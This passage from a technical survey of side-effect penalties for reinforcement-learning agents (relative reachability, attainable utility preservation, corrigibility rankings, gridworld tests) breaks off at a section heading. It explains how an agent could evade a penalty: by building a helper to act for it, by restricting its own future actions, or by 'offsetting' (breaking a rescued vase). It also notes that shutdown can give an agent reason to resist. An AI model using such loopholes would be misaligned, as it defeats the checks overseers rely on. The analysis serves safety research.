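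This argument requires the reward and the penalty to be on a sensible common scale. If a designer multiplies the task reward by ten and leaves β unchanged, the agent accepts ten times as much damage. In gridworld experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 in each world and kept the one with the best average score on a performance function that the agent does not observe. That function represents the designer's true preferences, so this tuning is possible only where someone can already score the agent's behavior correctly. The weights also left plenty of room for exceptions. The task earned 50 in the three main test worlds, so even a weight of 300 could have ruled out losing a single state only in a world with fewer than six states.

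### Farther away and gone

Discounted reachability measures delay and permanent loss on the same scale. With $\gamma_r$ = 0.99, a state 10 steps away has a reachability of 0.90 and a state 50 steps away has 0.61. An action that moves a state from 10 steps away to 50 adds 0.30 to the sum that RR averages. Permanently losing a state that was 100 steps away adds 0.37, only slightly more.

Suppose a robot must choose between two actions. Locking a connecting door forces a detour that puts ten places 50 steps away instead of 10. Bricking up a storeroom makes eight places that were 100 steps away permanently unreachable. Locking the door adds 2.99 to the sum and bricking up the storeroom adds 2.93, so the robot bricks up the storeroom.

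Undiscounted reachability gets this choice right, since the detour has a penalty of 0 and the storeroom has a penalty of 8/|S|. But it treats a place one step away and a place a million steps away as equally reachable, so a robot could turn a short errand into a journey of months without penalty. AUP does not have this option in practice, and Krakovna and colleagues left its undiscounted version out of their experiments because of convergence problems.

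A discount factor closer to 1 also helps. At 0.999, increasing the distance to a place from 10 to 50 steps adds only 0.04 to the penalty, while losing access to a place 100 steps away adds 0.90. The difficulty of telling a longer trip from a lost place returns at distances ten times as large, so the discount factor has to suit the size of the world. A designer could also use the general value-difference formula to include each state twice, once with discounting and once without, and give the undiscounted term more weight, but would then have to choose that weight.

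### Whose abilities the penalty measures

Both penalties measure what the agent itself could do. Suppose a robot locks the workshop and keeps the only key. People outside can no longer get in unless the robot lets them. But the robot can open the door whenever it likes, so every state is still reachable for it, including states in which people are at work inside. The undiscounted RR penalty is therefore zero, and the AUP penalty reflects only the small delay of unlocking.

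Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, criticize earlier work on side effects for this reason and propose rewarding the agent for how well others can do afterwards. In their basic setting, the agent works alone until its task ends, and then others act in the same environment. The agent does not know exactly who they are or what they want, but it has a probability distribution P over possible value functions V, each of which gives the reward that others can expect from a state. While the task continues, the agent receives its own reward $r_1$ times $\alpha_1$. At the step that ends the task in state s′, it receives

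$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\, \alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\, V(s')$$

The paper calls $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ *caring coefficients*. If $\alpha_1$ = 1 and $\alpha_2$ = 0, the agent ignores everyone else.

The test world is a gridworld with a factory that opens with a single key. Suppose the robot loses 1 per step, putting the key back takes three extra steps, and the next worker can earn 10 with the key and nothing without it. Without discounting and with $\alpha_1$ = 1, the robot returns the key if $\alpha_2$ is above 0.3. Now suppose there is only a 10 percent chance that the next worker needs the key, and that a worker who doesn't need it earns 10 anyway. Returning the key then adds only 1 to the expected value, so $\alpha_2$ has to be above 3. A variant of the reward uses the worst case instead of the average. In the worst case, the next worker earns 10 if the key is returned and 0 if it isn't,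 so the threshold is 0.3 again.

These versions also encourage the agent to help people, which goes beyond avoiding harm. To remove that incentive, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues replace V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Since

$$\min\big(V(s'), V(s_0)\big) = V(s_0) - \max\big(V(s_0) - V(s'),\ 0\big)$$

this is the same kind of loss that RR counts, measured once at the end against the starting-state baseline and with other people's prospects in place of the agent's. They note that the agent may still do damage and then do just enough good to make up for it. A further variant looks at skills that others have and rewards the agent for finishing in a state where those skills can still be used, which is closer to protecting people's options than their expected rewards.

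Measuring other people's prospects requires information that RR and AUP were designed to do without. Someone has to supply the distribution over value functions, and the penalty doesn't protect people whose interests that distribution leaves out. The agent can also still trade the penalty against its own reward. For example, a robot with $\alpha_2$ = 0.2 leaves with the key.

### A helper that acts in the agent's place

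An agent can also keep its own measured abilities constant while something it has built does what the penalty is meant to discourage. Stuart Armstrong, who had designed impact penalties himself, raised this objection in a series of posts. In *Appendix*, a post on how a subagent could become powerful, Armstrong (2020) describes a robot in a long corridor. The robot earns its task reward by pressing a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and entering one lets the robot teleport anywhere from then on.

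The designer does not want the robot to gain this power, so the auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting. The optimal value of this goal depends on how many moves the robot is from the nearest teleporter, which is two at the start. With a large enough penalty weight, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from a teleporter, so the penalty works as intended.

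Suppose the robot can assemble a helper from parts lying nearby. While building, the robot stays two moves from a teleporter, and the fastest way to the red button is still for the robot itself to walk to the teleporter, so the optimal value does not change and there is no penalty. Armstrong's later post, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), adds that the robot can program the helper to stay idle for its first two turns, so that switching it on does not change the value either. The robot then does nothing forever, which incurs no penalty under the stepwise baseline, while the helper walks into a teleporter and presses the blue button. The robot gains from this whenever the walk down the corridor takes at least three turns longer than building the helper.

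Under the inaction baseline, the penalty does not disappear when the robot stops moving, but Armstrong's second post shows that a helper can still get around a penalty on gains in ability. In this version, any robot can walk to the red button, and the shortest route to the blue button passes close to the red one. The robot must avoid that route because it could press the red button sooner from there than from its starting point. A helper can take the route as long as it does not obey the robot. If the robot could order the helper onto the red button, the robot's own ability would rise as the helper came near.

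The helper is not allowed to press the red button either, because the robot could then collect the auxiliary reward by waiting. The penalty therefore still has some effect, but a weaker one, because it now restricts pressing the button rather than being able to press it.

If the robot gives its only legs to the helper, it can no longer reach the red button, and a penalty on losses applies unless the helper will go there on command. Armstrong concludes that, with the inaction baseline, helpers undermine the purpose of AUP much more than that of RR, because AUP is meant to limit the agent's power while RR is meant to keep states reachable. Adding inaction rollouts to the stepwise baseline gives roughly the same result. The robot really does wait after building the helper, so the helper cannot behave differently in the rollout than in reality.

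The argument also holds without the helper. Optimal values assume that the agent could switch to the best policy for each auxiliary goal, so the agent can lower them by restricting its own future actions. In Armstrong's example, a robot that makes itself unable to turn while walking can take the short route past the red button, because it can no longer turn toward the button.

In a comment on *Appendix*, Turner called the problem the "primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". He expected that a better definition of the agent's power could solve it, because the fault lies in a design choice and not in the difficulty of specifying human values. He later proposed removing the separate auxiliary goals and penalizing the agent for becoming better able to earn its own task reward, which is the ability that makes a helper worth building.

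The repair leaves a gap, which Armstrong also pointed out. Suppose building a helper is close to the best way to do the task anyway. The robot programs the helper to delay everyone by one turn if it is finished on time, and to start work at once if it is finished a turn late. At each turn, building and pausing then lead to the same expected task reward, so building has no penalty. The repair also no longer protects vases, since breaking one does not change how much reward the robot can get for delivering boxes.

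### Does a usable weight exist?

These cases reflect a disagreement about whether a simple formula can measure impact at all. A reader commenting on *Subagents and impact measures* argued that AUP fails to distinguish a helper from an independent person. When a child breaks a vase, people use many facts, such as the child's age, to decide who is responsible, and the reader predicted that a robust penalty will need similar facts about its environment. Turner replied that responsibility is a distraction and that simple measures already work in complex environments. Armstrong's post supports the reader on one point. A helper need not resemble an agent, since the robot could set a boulder rolling instead, so a rule against helpers would have to specify which objects count.

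The disagreement is also about β, the weight on the penalty. Suppose the robot can do nothing, carry out a useful plan with a reward of 0.6 and a penalty of 1, or carry out a catastrophic plan with a reward of 1. If the catastrophe has a penalty of 10, the robot chooses the useful plan for every β between about 0.044 and 0.6. A cautious designer can then start with a high β and lower it slowly until the robot acts, and the robot will choose the useful plan first. If the catastrophe has a penalty of only 1.5, it becomes better than doing nothing once β falls below about 0.67, before the useful plan does at 0.6. The catastrophe also remains better than the useful plan at every lower β, so no weight makes the robot choose the useful plan.

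Supporters of these penalties therefore need catastrophes to have a far higher ratio of penalty to reward than useful plans. Skeptics expect that a penalty strong enough to stop catastrophes will also stop most useful work. Helpers can lower the ratio for catastrophes. If the robot can reduce a catastrophe's penalty to 0.1 by acting through a helper, a designer who lowers the penalty weight β from a high value will permit the catastrophe long before the useful plan.

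The weight may also change from step to step, as in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. The paper takes its penalty from AUP but replaces the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be smaller models, simple rules or estimates of uncertainty. Each overseer scores the candidate actions, and the system weighs the combined penalty against the main agent's preferences. An action can still be chosen despite the penalty if its usefulness score is high enough.

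### Budgets and strict priority

A designer can instead set a budget, so that the agent maximizes its task reward while keeping its total penalty below a fixed limit. No reward can then lead the agent to choose a catastrophe whose penalty exceeds the limit. But damage within the budget doesn't lower the agent's score. In the first section's example, breaking the vase and breaking the eggs each had a total penalty of 0.3. A budget of 0.3 lets the robot make the omelette, but it also lets the robot break the vase by taking the straight route, which is worth 0.59 compared with 0.48 for the detour.

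Giving the penalty strict priority over the task reward restricts the agent more than weighting does. The agent first makes the penalty as small as it can, then uses the reward only to choose among the actions that tie.

| | Weighted penalty | Budget | Strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break eggs for an omelette | allowed if the reward is large enough | allowed within the budget | forbidden |
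| Break a vase to save two steps | prevented by a suitable weight | allowed within the budget | forbidden |
| Do great damage for a huge reward | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |

A weight and a budget together would give the desired result in all three rows, at the cost of two numbers to choose.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks a penalty modeled on AUP above the task reward. A corrigible agent lets people correct it and shut it down. The paper's agent has five objectives, in descending order of importance: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, leaving a set of auxiliary functions unchanged (the AUP term), and doing the task. Ranking the AUP term below the off switch is sensible because ordinary AUP also counts the agent's own shutdown as a loss of ability, which could otherwise give the agent a reason to resist.

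Nayebi describes the ranking as lexicographic, the technical term for strict priority, but the formula is a weighted sum. The weights are far enough apart to have the effect of a ranking, which is possible because the task reward never exceeds a bound B in size. For the AUP term, the condition is

$$\alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5$$

where $\alpha_4$ and $\alpha_5$ are the weights of the AUP term and the task, and $|c_{\min}|$ is the size of the smallest penalty above zero. The term averages over the auxiliary functions, so the dilution from the thousand-state world returns. With B = 1 and 1,000 functions, an action that takes one function from 1 to 0 has a penalty of 0.001, and $\alpha_4$ has to be more than 2,000 times $\alpha_5$. Smaller changes need a still larger gap. In the version published in 2026, Nayebi suggests rounding every penalty up to the next multiple of some ε.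 With ε = 0.1, a factor of 20 is enough, but then the slightest effect counts as 0.1.

Unlike AUP, the term also compares the expected values of the auxiliary functions in the next state, not what the best policy could achieve from there. It therefore protects an ability only if one of the functions already describes it. One function in the 2026 version describes people's ability to turn the agent off. It gives the highest probability with which anything in the environment, such as a person at the switch, could do so within a set number of steps while the agent does nothing. The earlier version compared the next state with the present one, which would have penalized the agent for changes that people make. The 2026 version uses the stepwise inaction baseline instead.

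For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the best policy waits for approval, leaves the off switch alone, tells the truth and has an AUP penalty of zero. The result extends to many steps only if the safety margin of each objective exceeds $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the first four weights plus B times the fifth. The margin for the AUP term is less than $\alpha_4$, and $B_{\max}$ is more than four times $\alpha_4$, so $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ must be below 1/8. The discount factor $\gamma$ must then be below 1/9, so the agent gives almost no weight to anything beyond the next step. The theorem therefore doesn't cover long plans, in which an agent might gradually lose or gain abilities.

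Nayebi assumes that creating a helper agent is a separate action and that the new agent inherits all five objectives. This would block Armstrong's robot if it used that action, but not if it assembled a helper from spare parts through ordinary movements. Checking the result afterwards is not a general solution, because Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the conditions. A check over a limited number of steps is feasible.

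## How the choice of auxiliary goals decides what is protected

Nayebi's attainable utility preservation (AUP) term protects an ability only if one of its functions describes that ability. Ordinary AUP has a similar but less obvious limit, because it measures ability only through the optimal values of its auxiliary goals. Turner's thesis describes optimal value in a way that makes this limit easy to see.

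### Optimal value as a best match

Take one policy and one starting state, and count how many steps the robot spends in each state, giving later steps less weight through the discount factor γ. Turner calls the resulting list of numbers a *visit distribution*. The numbers always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. A robot in the Garden of the five-state world has three such visit patterns to choose from:

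| Policy | Discounted steps in the Garden | Discounted steps in the Street |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the Garden | 10 | 0 |
| Go to the Street and stay there | 1 | 9 |
| Walk back and forth | 5.26 | 4.74 |

If a reward R depends only on the state, a policy's value is its visits to each state times the reward there, added up. The optimal value is the highest total that any available pattern f gives:

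$$V^*_R(s) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}(s)}\ \sum_{x} f(x)\, R(x)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}(s)$ is the set of patterns available from s. For the goal that gives 1 per step in the Street, the three patterns have values 0, 9 and 4.74, so the optimal value is 9. It would still be 9 if the robot could no longer stay in the Garden, because that pattern does not have the highest value for this goal.

Each auxiliary goal therefore measures how far the set of patterns extends in only one direction. Suppose the auxiliary set contains only the Garden goal and the Street goal, and the robot drops from the Balcony into the Garden. The optimal value rises from 9 to 10 for the Garden goal and from 8.1 to 9 for the Street goal. A measure that counts only losses gives a penalty of zero, although the robot can no longer reach the Hall or the Balcony. AUP gives a penalty, but only for the two small gains.

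Adding auxiliary goals lets the penalty detect more kinds of lost value. Turner proves that in a deterministic world, one goal per state, that of being in that state, is enough to reconstruct the map of which states lead to which, provided the designer knows each goal's optimal value in every state. This works because, for the goal of being in a state y, the states with the highest value apart from y itself are those from which y can be reached in one step.

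The result fails when actions can have random outcomes. Suppose the robot can walk to either of two places, and can also press a button that sends it to one of them at random. Removing the button doesn't change the optimal value of any goal measured by average reward, because going straight to the better place is always at least as good as pressing it.

### How likely a random goal is to register a loss

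In the 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues draw the auxiliary goals at random, giving each state a reward between 0 and 1. To see what such goals can miss, consider a robot in a lobby with 20 rooms around it. Each room is one step away, and once the robot enters one, it stays there for good. Suppose for now that each goal gives a random reward in each room and none in the lobby, regardless of what else has happened in the building. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a goal's optimal value in the lobby is 9 times the highest of its 20 rewards.

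Now the robot wrecks one room. A goal's optimal value falls only if that room had the highest reward, which has a probability of 1/20. More generally, with n rooms and k independent goals, the probability that at least one goal registers the loss is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^k$$

Suppose each auxiliary goal gives 1 in a single room, chosen independently at random, and 0 elsewhere. If the agent loses access to one room in a 20-room building, the chance that at least one goal rewards that room is 23 percent with 5 goals and 79 percent with 30. Raising the chance to 95 percent takes 59 goals, or about 3,000 in a building with 1,000 rooms. Assigning one goal to each room instead guarantees that the loss is registered, and takes only as many goals as there are rooms.

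Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary set once for each trial. If no goal in that set ranks the wrecked room highest, the penalty for wrecking it stays zero however long the agent trains.

A broad loss, such as when a robot gets trapped or breaks down, is much harder to miss than a narrow one. If a robot loses access to all but one of 20 rooms, a random goal loses value unless the remaining room was its best, so a single goal has a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss.

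| Rooms lost, out of 20 | Chance that 1 random goal registers it | 5 random goals | 30 random goals | Average scaled penalty, random goals | Scaled penalty, one goal per room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 23% | 79% | 0.25% of λ | 5% of λ |
| 10 | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% | 4.5% of λ | 50% of λ |
| 19 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 47.5% of λ | 95% of λ |

The last two columns give the average PENALTY divided by the average SCALE, and they show a second weakness of random goals. Even when the lost room was a goal's best, the next best is usually almost as good. With 20 rooms, the highest reward averages 20/21, and after one room is lost, the highest of the remaining 19 averages 19/20. The average penalty for losing one room is therefore 1/n² of the total instead of 1/n, so random goals would need a weight 20 times as large to give the same average penalty.

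Turner proves a result that seems to contradict these numbers. If every state gets its own continuous random reward, two different states have exactly the same optimal value with probability zero. The optimal value for a single random goal therefore changes at least slightly whenever the agent ends up in a different state, including when the robot takes an ordinary step. To tell damage from movement, the penalty has to be larger for damage, and a random goal that ranks the wrecked room low does not make it larger.

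### How the designer describes the world

Using one goal per state penalizes every loss, but the size of the penalty depends on how finely the designer divides the world into states. If a dial with 100 positions replaces the doormat in the room with the vase, the room has 200 states. Breaking the vase then gives an undiscounted relative reachability (RR) penalty of 0.5, and jamming the dial gives 0.99.

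Suppose the dial stays the same but the designer records it only as "low" or "high". There are now four states, and jamming the dial makes two of them unreachable, for an RR of 0.5.

A more detailed description can also make damage look trivial. Suppose the dial has 100 positions again, but the description of the vase distinguishes 99 arrangements of its shards, which the robot can rearrange freely. The vase now has 100 conditions, one whole and 99 broken, and the room has 10,000 states. Breaking the vase makes 100 of them unreachable, for an RR of 0.01. The added detail about broken vases reduces the penalty for breaking one by a factor of 50.

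Random goals have the same problem if every complete state has its own reward. When distances hardly matter, the chance that a goal's best state has been lost equals the share of states lost. The probability that breaking the vase removes the best state of at least one of five random goals is then 97 percent under the coarse description and 5 percent under the detailed one.

The lobby example changes for the same reason. If only one of the 20 rooms can be wrecked and each complete state has its own reward, being in room 3 of an intact building is a different state from being in room 3 of a damaged one. A robot in the intact building can reach 39 final states, 20 with the building intact and 19 with it damaged. Once it has wrecked the room, it can reach only the 19. Because it has lost 20 of the 39 states, a single goal registers the damage about half the time instead of 5 percent of the time.

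Krakovna and colleagues' general formula allows unequal weights $w_x$, so the designer could give half the total weight to states with a whole vase, however many there are. The size of the penalty would then no longer depend on the number of shard arrangements. But the designer would first have to decide that the vase deserves its own category.

### Whether the values of different goals move together

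Turner and colleagues hope that random goals will also protect the correct one because they conjecture that optimal values are correlated across a wide range of goals. If the values were unrelated, they argue, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of random goals before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects", but five sufficed in their gridworlds.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, found that one auxiliary goal could be enough in much larger worlds. They suspected the same explanation, that destroying things lowers the optimal value of many goals at once, so any single goal is likely to be affected. They didn't measure the correlation between goals.

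In the five-state world with γ = 0.9, the optimal value of the Hall goal is 9 at Home, 10 in the Hall, 9 on the Balcony and 0 in the other two places. In the same order, the values of the Balcony goal are 8.1, 9, 10, 0 and 0, and their correlation with the Hall goal's values across the five places is 0.99. The values of the Garden goal are 7.29, 8.1, 9, 10 and 9, and their correlation with the Hall goal's values is −0.73. The values of two goals are positively correlated when the goals are on the same side of a one-way drop and negatively correlated when they are on opposite sides. So the conjecture may hold in one world and fail in another, and even within one world it may hold only for some pairs of goals.

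The success of five goals also has a simpler explanation. If a side effect cuts off half of the equally near states, at least one of five random goals loses attainable value with a probability of 97 percent, even if their rewards are unrelated to one another and to the correct goal. The result shows that the side effects in those gridworlds were broad enough to affect random goals. It is weaker evidence that preserving random goals also preserves an arbitrary correct goal.

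How much a missed loss matters depends on how narrow the correct goal is. If the correct goal resembles the auxiliary goals, with a random reward for each of the 20 rooms, losing one room lowers its optimal value by only 0.25 percent on average, so it hardly matters that the penalty usually misses the loss. But if the correct goal is to be in room 7, because the medicine is there, wrecking that room lowers the goal's optimal value from 9 to 0, and a penalty based on five random auxiliary goals still misses this loss 77 percent of the time.

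Turner's thesis tests agents on goals they never saw, scoring each agent by its reward over the first ten steps plus the optimal value of a new goal from then on. Over 1,000 new random goals, the AUP agent scored higher than an ordinary agent on 78 percent in one gridworld and 49 percent in the other. Turner is unsure why the second result differs. The new goals came from the same kind of random draw as the auxiliary goals, which makes the test easier. Turner also scored the agents on one narrow goal per gridworld, which subtracted reward for the side effect. The AUP agent did far better on these, but Turner notes that the method was designed to pass them.

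### A bound that holds for every goal

An agent can protect the correct goal without any auxiliary set if it keeps a way back to where it started. Proposition 1 in the appendix of the 2020 paper by Turner and colleagues gives the amount. If state s can reach state s′ with certainty in k₁ steps, and s′ can reach s with certainty in k₂ steps, then for every reward function with values between 0 and 1,

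$$\big|V^*_R(s) - V^*_R(s')\big| \ \leq\ \frac{1 - \gamma^{\max(k_1,\,k_2)}}{1-\gamma} \ <\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

For the proof, suppose the robot is k steps from its starting state. It can walk back, earning at least 0 per step, and then follow the optimal plan from there. This is worth at least $\gamma^k$ times the optimal value at the start, so the loss is at most (1 − $\gamma^k$) times that value. The optimal value cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). The same argument works in the other direction.

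With γ = 0.9 and a five-step way back, a goal can have lost at most 4.1 out of a possible 10. With γ = 0.996, the default in Turner and colleagues' 2019 experiments, the limit is about 5 out of a possible 250, or 2 percent. The bound covers the correct goal even if nobody has written it down, as long as its rewards lie between 0 and 1. If they range from −1 to 1, the bound doubles.

The bound is useless once the robot can no longer return to its earlier state, even after something as ordinary as making an omelette, because the loss can then be as large as the whole value of the goal.

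The same proof works for any baseline state b, and discounted reachability can replace the number of steps. If the reachability discount equals γ and rewards are never negative, the agent's present state c satisfies

$$V^*_R(b) - V^*_R(c) \ \leq\ \big(1 - R(c; b)\big)\, V^*_R(b)$$

The factor 1 − R(c; b) is the unreachability penalty. A goal that gives 1 for each step in b and 0 elsewhere loses exactly this share of its value. This is therefore the largest share of its value that any goal without negative rewards could have lost. RR and AUP instead average over their goals. In the lobby example, unreachability is 1 after the robot wrecks a single room, so it always penalizes a narrow loss, whereas an average can make the penalty for such a loss very small.

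Turner and colleagues also use Proposition 1 to argue that AUP penalizes actions in proportion to how irreversible they are. The proposition supports this only for actions that are easy to undo. An action that the robot can undo in one step changes the optimal value of any goal by at most 1, so its penalty is small. But the proposition gives no lower limit on the penalty for irreversible actions. For example, wrecking a room is irreversible, but its penalty is zero if no goal in the set ranks that room highest.

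### Average optimal value and power

Turner's thesis defines the *attainable utility distance* between two outcomes as the average absolute difference in optimal value over a distribution of reward functions. If the designer draws AUP's auxiliary goals at random from that distribution, the penalty, averaged over the goals, is a sample estimate of this distance times λγ. Drawing more goals makes the estimate more accurate, but cannot correct a distribution that gives little weight to what people care about.

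This connects the penalty to power, which Turner defines as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The starting point is the optimal value of a state, averaged over the distribution. Turner then subtracts the reward for being in the state now, which the agent can no longer influence, and rescales the result to a reward per step:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

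In the lobby, POWER is the average of the highest of 20 random rewards, about 0.952. It falls to 0.95 after the robot wrecks one room, and it is 0.5 for a robot shut in a single room.

Turner proves that the attainable utility distance is at least as large as the change in average optimal value. An action that greatly increases or decreases the agent's power therefore has a large expected penalty. The distance can also be large when average optimal value does not change. Suppose one corridor leads only to room 1 and another leads only to room 2, each one step away. The average optimal value is the same in both corridors, because a random reward for either room averages 1/2. But the two rewards differ by 1/3 on average, so with γ = 0.9 the distance between the corridors is 3. Swapping one corridor for the other would be penalized under AUP, but not under a penalty on changes in average power.

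Power also depends on the distribution of goals. If every goal in the distribution rewards only being switched off, the switched-off state has the most power. Turner's theorems about power therefore compare a distribution with all the versions of it that assign the same rewards to different states. If one state offers a copy of every useful visit pattern that a second state offers, the first has at least as much power as the second under at least half of these versions, ties aside. This supports the intuition that more options mean more power, but the distribution that describes what people want may not be among that half.

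Some pairs of states have similar optimal values whatever auxiliary goals are chosen. For example, if two corridors both lead straight into the same elevator, the states the robot visits differ only at the first step, so with rewards between 0 and 1 the corridors' optimal values differ by at most 1.

### Ways to choose the set

Turner's thesis includes a model of the problem in which the ideal set has a definite answer. The agent does not know the correct reward at first, but at each step it has a probability p of learning it. D is the distribution of rewards that might turn out to be correct, and $\bar R$ is their average. The best policy until that moment is the one that maximizes

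$$\bar{R}(s) - \frac{p}{1-p}\ \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\big[V^*_R(s^{\varnothing}) - V^*_R(s)\big]$$

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ, where $s^{\varnothing}$ is the state the world would be in had the agent done nothing from the start. The right auxiliary goals are thus the possible correct goals, each weighted by its probability. If there is a 30 percent chance that people will want the medicine in room 7, losing that room should count for 30 percent of the agent's ability and not for 5 percent. Unlike AUP, the formula lets gains on some goals make up for losses on others.

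Turner concedes that D is hard to specify in practice, and regards the existing penalties as attempts to get reasonable behavior without knowing D. The methods differ in what they use in place of D.

| Auxiliary set | What the designer supplies | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every state, equal weights | a list of states | nothing entirely, but important states may count for little |
| Every state, chosen weights | a weight for each state or group of states | states whose importance the designer underrates |
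| Random rewards | the number of goals | narrow losses |
| Sampled future tasks | a distribution over goal states | states the sampling rarely or never covers |
| Earlier tasks | training on each task | things that none of the tasks involved |
| Goals learned from people | feedback | things that people do not mention |

The main argument against using every state is the amount of computation. In a world with 1,000 states, RR needs a million reachabilities, whereas 30 random goals need 30,000 values. In very large worlds, even one reward function that assigns each state a random reward becomes impractical, because an agent would need far too much experience to learn its optimal value. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli worked with billions of states, so they instead trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The agent first moved at random for 100,000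 steps, and the network learned to compress what the agent had seen into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward.

This makes the goal learnable, but changes what it can protect. The encoder keeps the information that most helps reconstruct images from random exploration, so an object that is small or rarely changes during that exploration may have almost no effect on the reward. The paper also tried a *random projection*, which replaces the autoencoder with a randomly weighted sum of the brightness of different parts of the image. In both cases, states that look alike get similar rewards, so these goals should be less sensitive than independent random rewards to damage that barely changes the image.

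Krakovna and colleagues, in the 2020 paper on future tasks, approximate the sum over all goal states with 10 sampled tasks. The algorithm draws a new sample at every step, which makes a large difference for losses that affect only a few states. With 20 rooms, the chance that 10 draws include the wrecked one is 40 percent. After ten steps and 100 draws, it is over 99 percent. As the agent learns from many samples, its estimate approaches the average over all states. A fixed set of 10 goals would leave out the same states throughout training.

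The neural-network version draws the 10 goals from a memory of 100 states that the agent has encountered. Whenever the agent reaches a state not in the memory, that state has a 1 percent chance of replacing a random stored one. The agent needs no list of states, but a room it has never entered cannot be among the goals.

Krakovna and colleagues also defend simple goals that consist only of reaching a state. They argue that more complex tasks often break down into such goals, and that an agent that has avoided breaking either of two vases can also do a task that needs both. This argument works well when each state is a complete description of the environment, because a state with both vases whole is then itself a goal. It works less well for tasks that depend on the route, such as staying out of a restricted area.

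In the 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues suggest using goals from earlier training. A designer could train an agent to handle vases, then to clean, and then to make products with the factory's equipment, before giving it a more ambitious task. The action values learned for the three earlier tasks would serve as the auxiliary set. The agent would then be penalized for changing anything relevant to vases, cleanliness or equipment, without a separate rule for each kind of damage. Turner and colleagues speculate that a small set like this would make agents cautious even when they can observe only part of their surroundings. A family photograph on the factory wall would not be protected unless damaging it also made a mess.

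People could also supply the goals. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the state weights from human feedback, and also learning which future tasks are likely. They are cautious about relying on human oversight alone, because it is unclear how well an agent can learn from it to avoid side effects. They expect this to depend on how varied the situations are in which people give feedback, and they suggest starting with an automatic penalty and refining it with feedback.

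A designer who mixes hand-picked goals with random ones again has to decide how to weight them. Suppose the designer learns that the medicine matters and adds one goal for room 7 to a set of 30 random ones. The new goal is worth 9 in the lobby and the random ones about 8.6 each, so the scaled penalty for losing the medicine, which could previously be zero, is now at least 3.4 percent of λ. To raise it to the 30 percent of the earlier example, the designer would have to count the medicine goal about 12 times.

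## Tests in small gridworlds

A gridworld is a room divided into squares. At each step the agent moves one square up, down, left or right, or does nothing. The room is small enough that a program can keep a table with an entry for every state. Three studies tested the penalties in gridworlds between 2018 and 2020. The researchers designed most of the worlds to test for one unwanted behavior that a poorly designed penalty would encourage, so the agent's route shows whether it has learned that behavior.

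### Every baseline with every measure

In the 2019 revision of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues test every combination of baseline and deviation measure to try to separate the bad behavior caused by each. They tested unreachability in a discounted and an undiscounted form. Relative reachability (RR) had four forms, because it could also count either losses only or changes in both directions. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) had two, because the team left out the undiscounted versions. With three baselines, that makes 24 penalties per world.

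The agents learned by Q-learning over 10,000 episodes. At first they acted entirely at random, then took random actions steadily less often over the first 9,000 episodes and none in the last 1,000. Krakovna and colleagues averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They rescaled the hidden performance score so that 1 means the agent did the task in the desired way and 0 means it showed the undesired behavior the gridworld was designed to provoke.

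#### Taking the sushi

In the sushi world, a conveyor belt moves a dish one square to the right after every action, and a customer at the end of the belt eats it. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square. One route leaves the dish alone, and an equally long one runs through the dish's square and knocks the dish off the belt. Knocking it off counts as interference because the task does not require it.

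The original world in the AI Safety Gridworlds suite had no reward, and the agents' learning did not converge. The team therefore added the goal square, according to *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post that summarizes the study.

An agent without a penalty has no reason to prefer either route, and it scored 0.8 because it left the dish alone most of the time. RR and AUP with the starting-state baseline scored 0 because the agent gains by saving the dish under these penalties, just as it gained by taking away the meal in the first section. With either inaction baseline, all penalties scored close to 1.

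Unreachability with the starting-state baseline also passed, but only because its penalty could not favor one route over another of the same length. The belt keeps moving whatever the agent does, so the agent can never return to the starting state and the penalty is 1 at every step.

#### Rescuing the vase and breaking it after all

In the vase world, a conveyor belt carries a vase that breaks when it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The agent should rescue the vase and then stand still. The failure to avoid is *offsetting*, in which the agent rescues the vase, collects the reward, and then puts the vase back on the belt, where it breaks.

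The inaction baseline leads the agent to put the vase back and let it break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Suppose the measure is 0.2 for each step on which the agent's vase is whole and the baseline's vase is broken. With 15 steps left, leaving the vase alone adds a penalty of 3β, while putting it back soon reduces the penalty to almost zero. The agent has already received its reward of 50, so breaking the vase gives a higher return for every positive β, and reducing β does not help.

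Discounted unreachability and discounted RR scored 0 with this baseline. Undiscounted RR passed when it counted only losses, because a rescued vase can still go back on the belt, so nothing has become unreachable. It failed when it also counted gains, because keeping the vase intact counts as a gain. Discounted AUP that counted only losses avoided offsetting in some runs, which Krakovna and colleagues attributed to incomplete convergence.

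Every penalty passed with the stepwise baseline, because putting the vase back can only add to the penalty the agent has already received. The starting-state baseline passed too, because the vase is whole in the starting state.

#### Pushing the box into a corner

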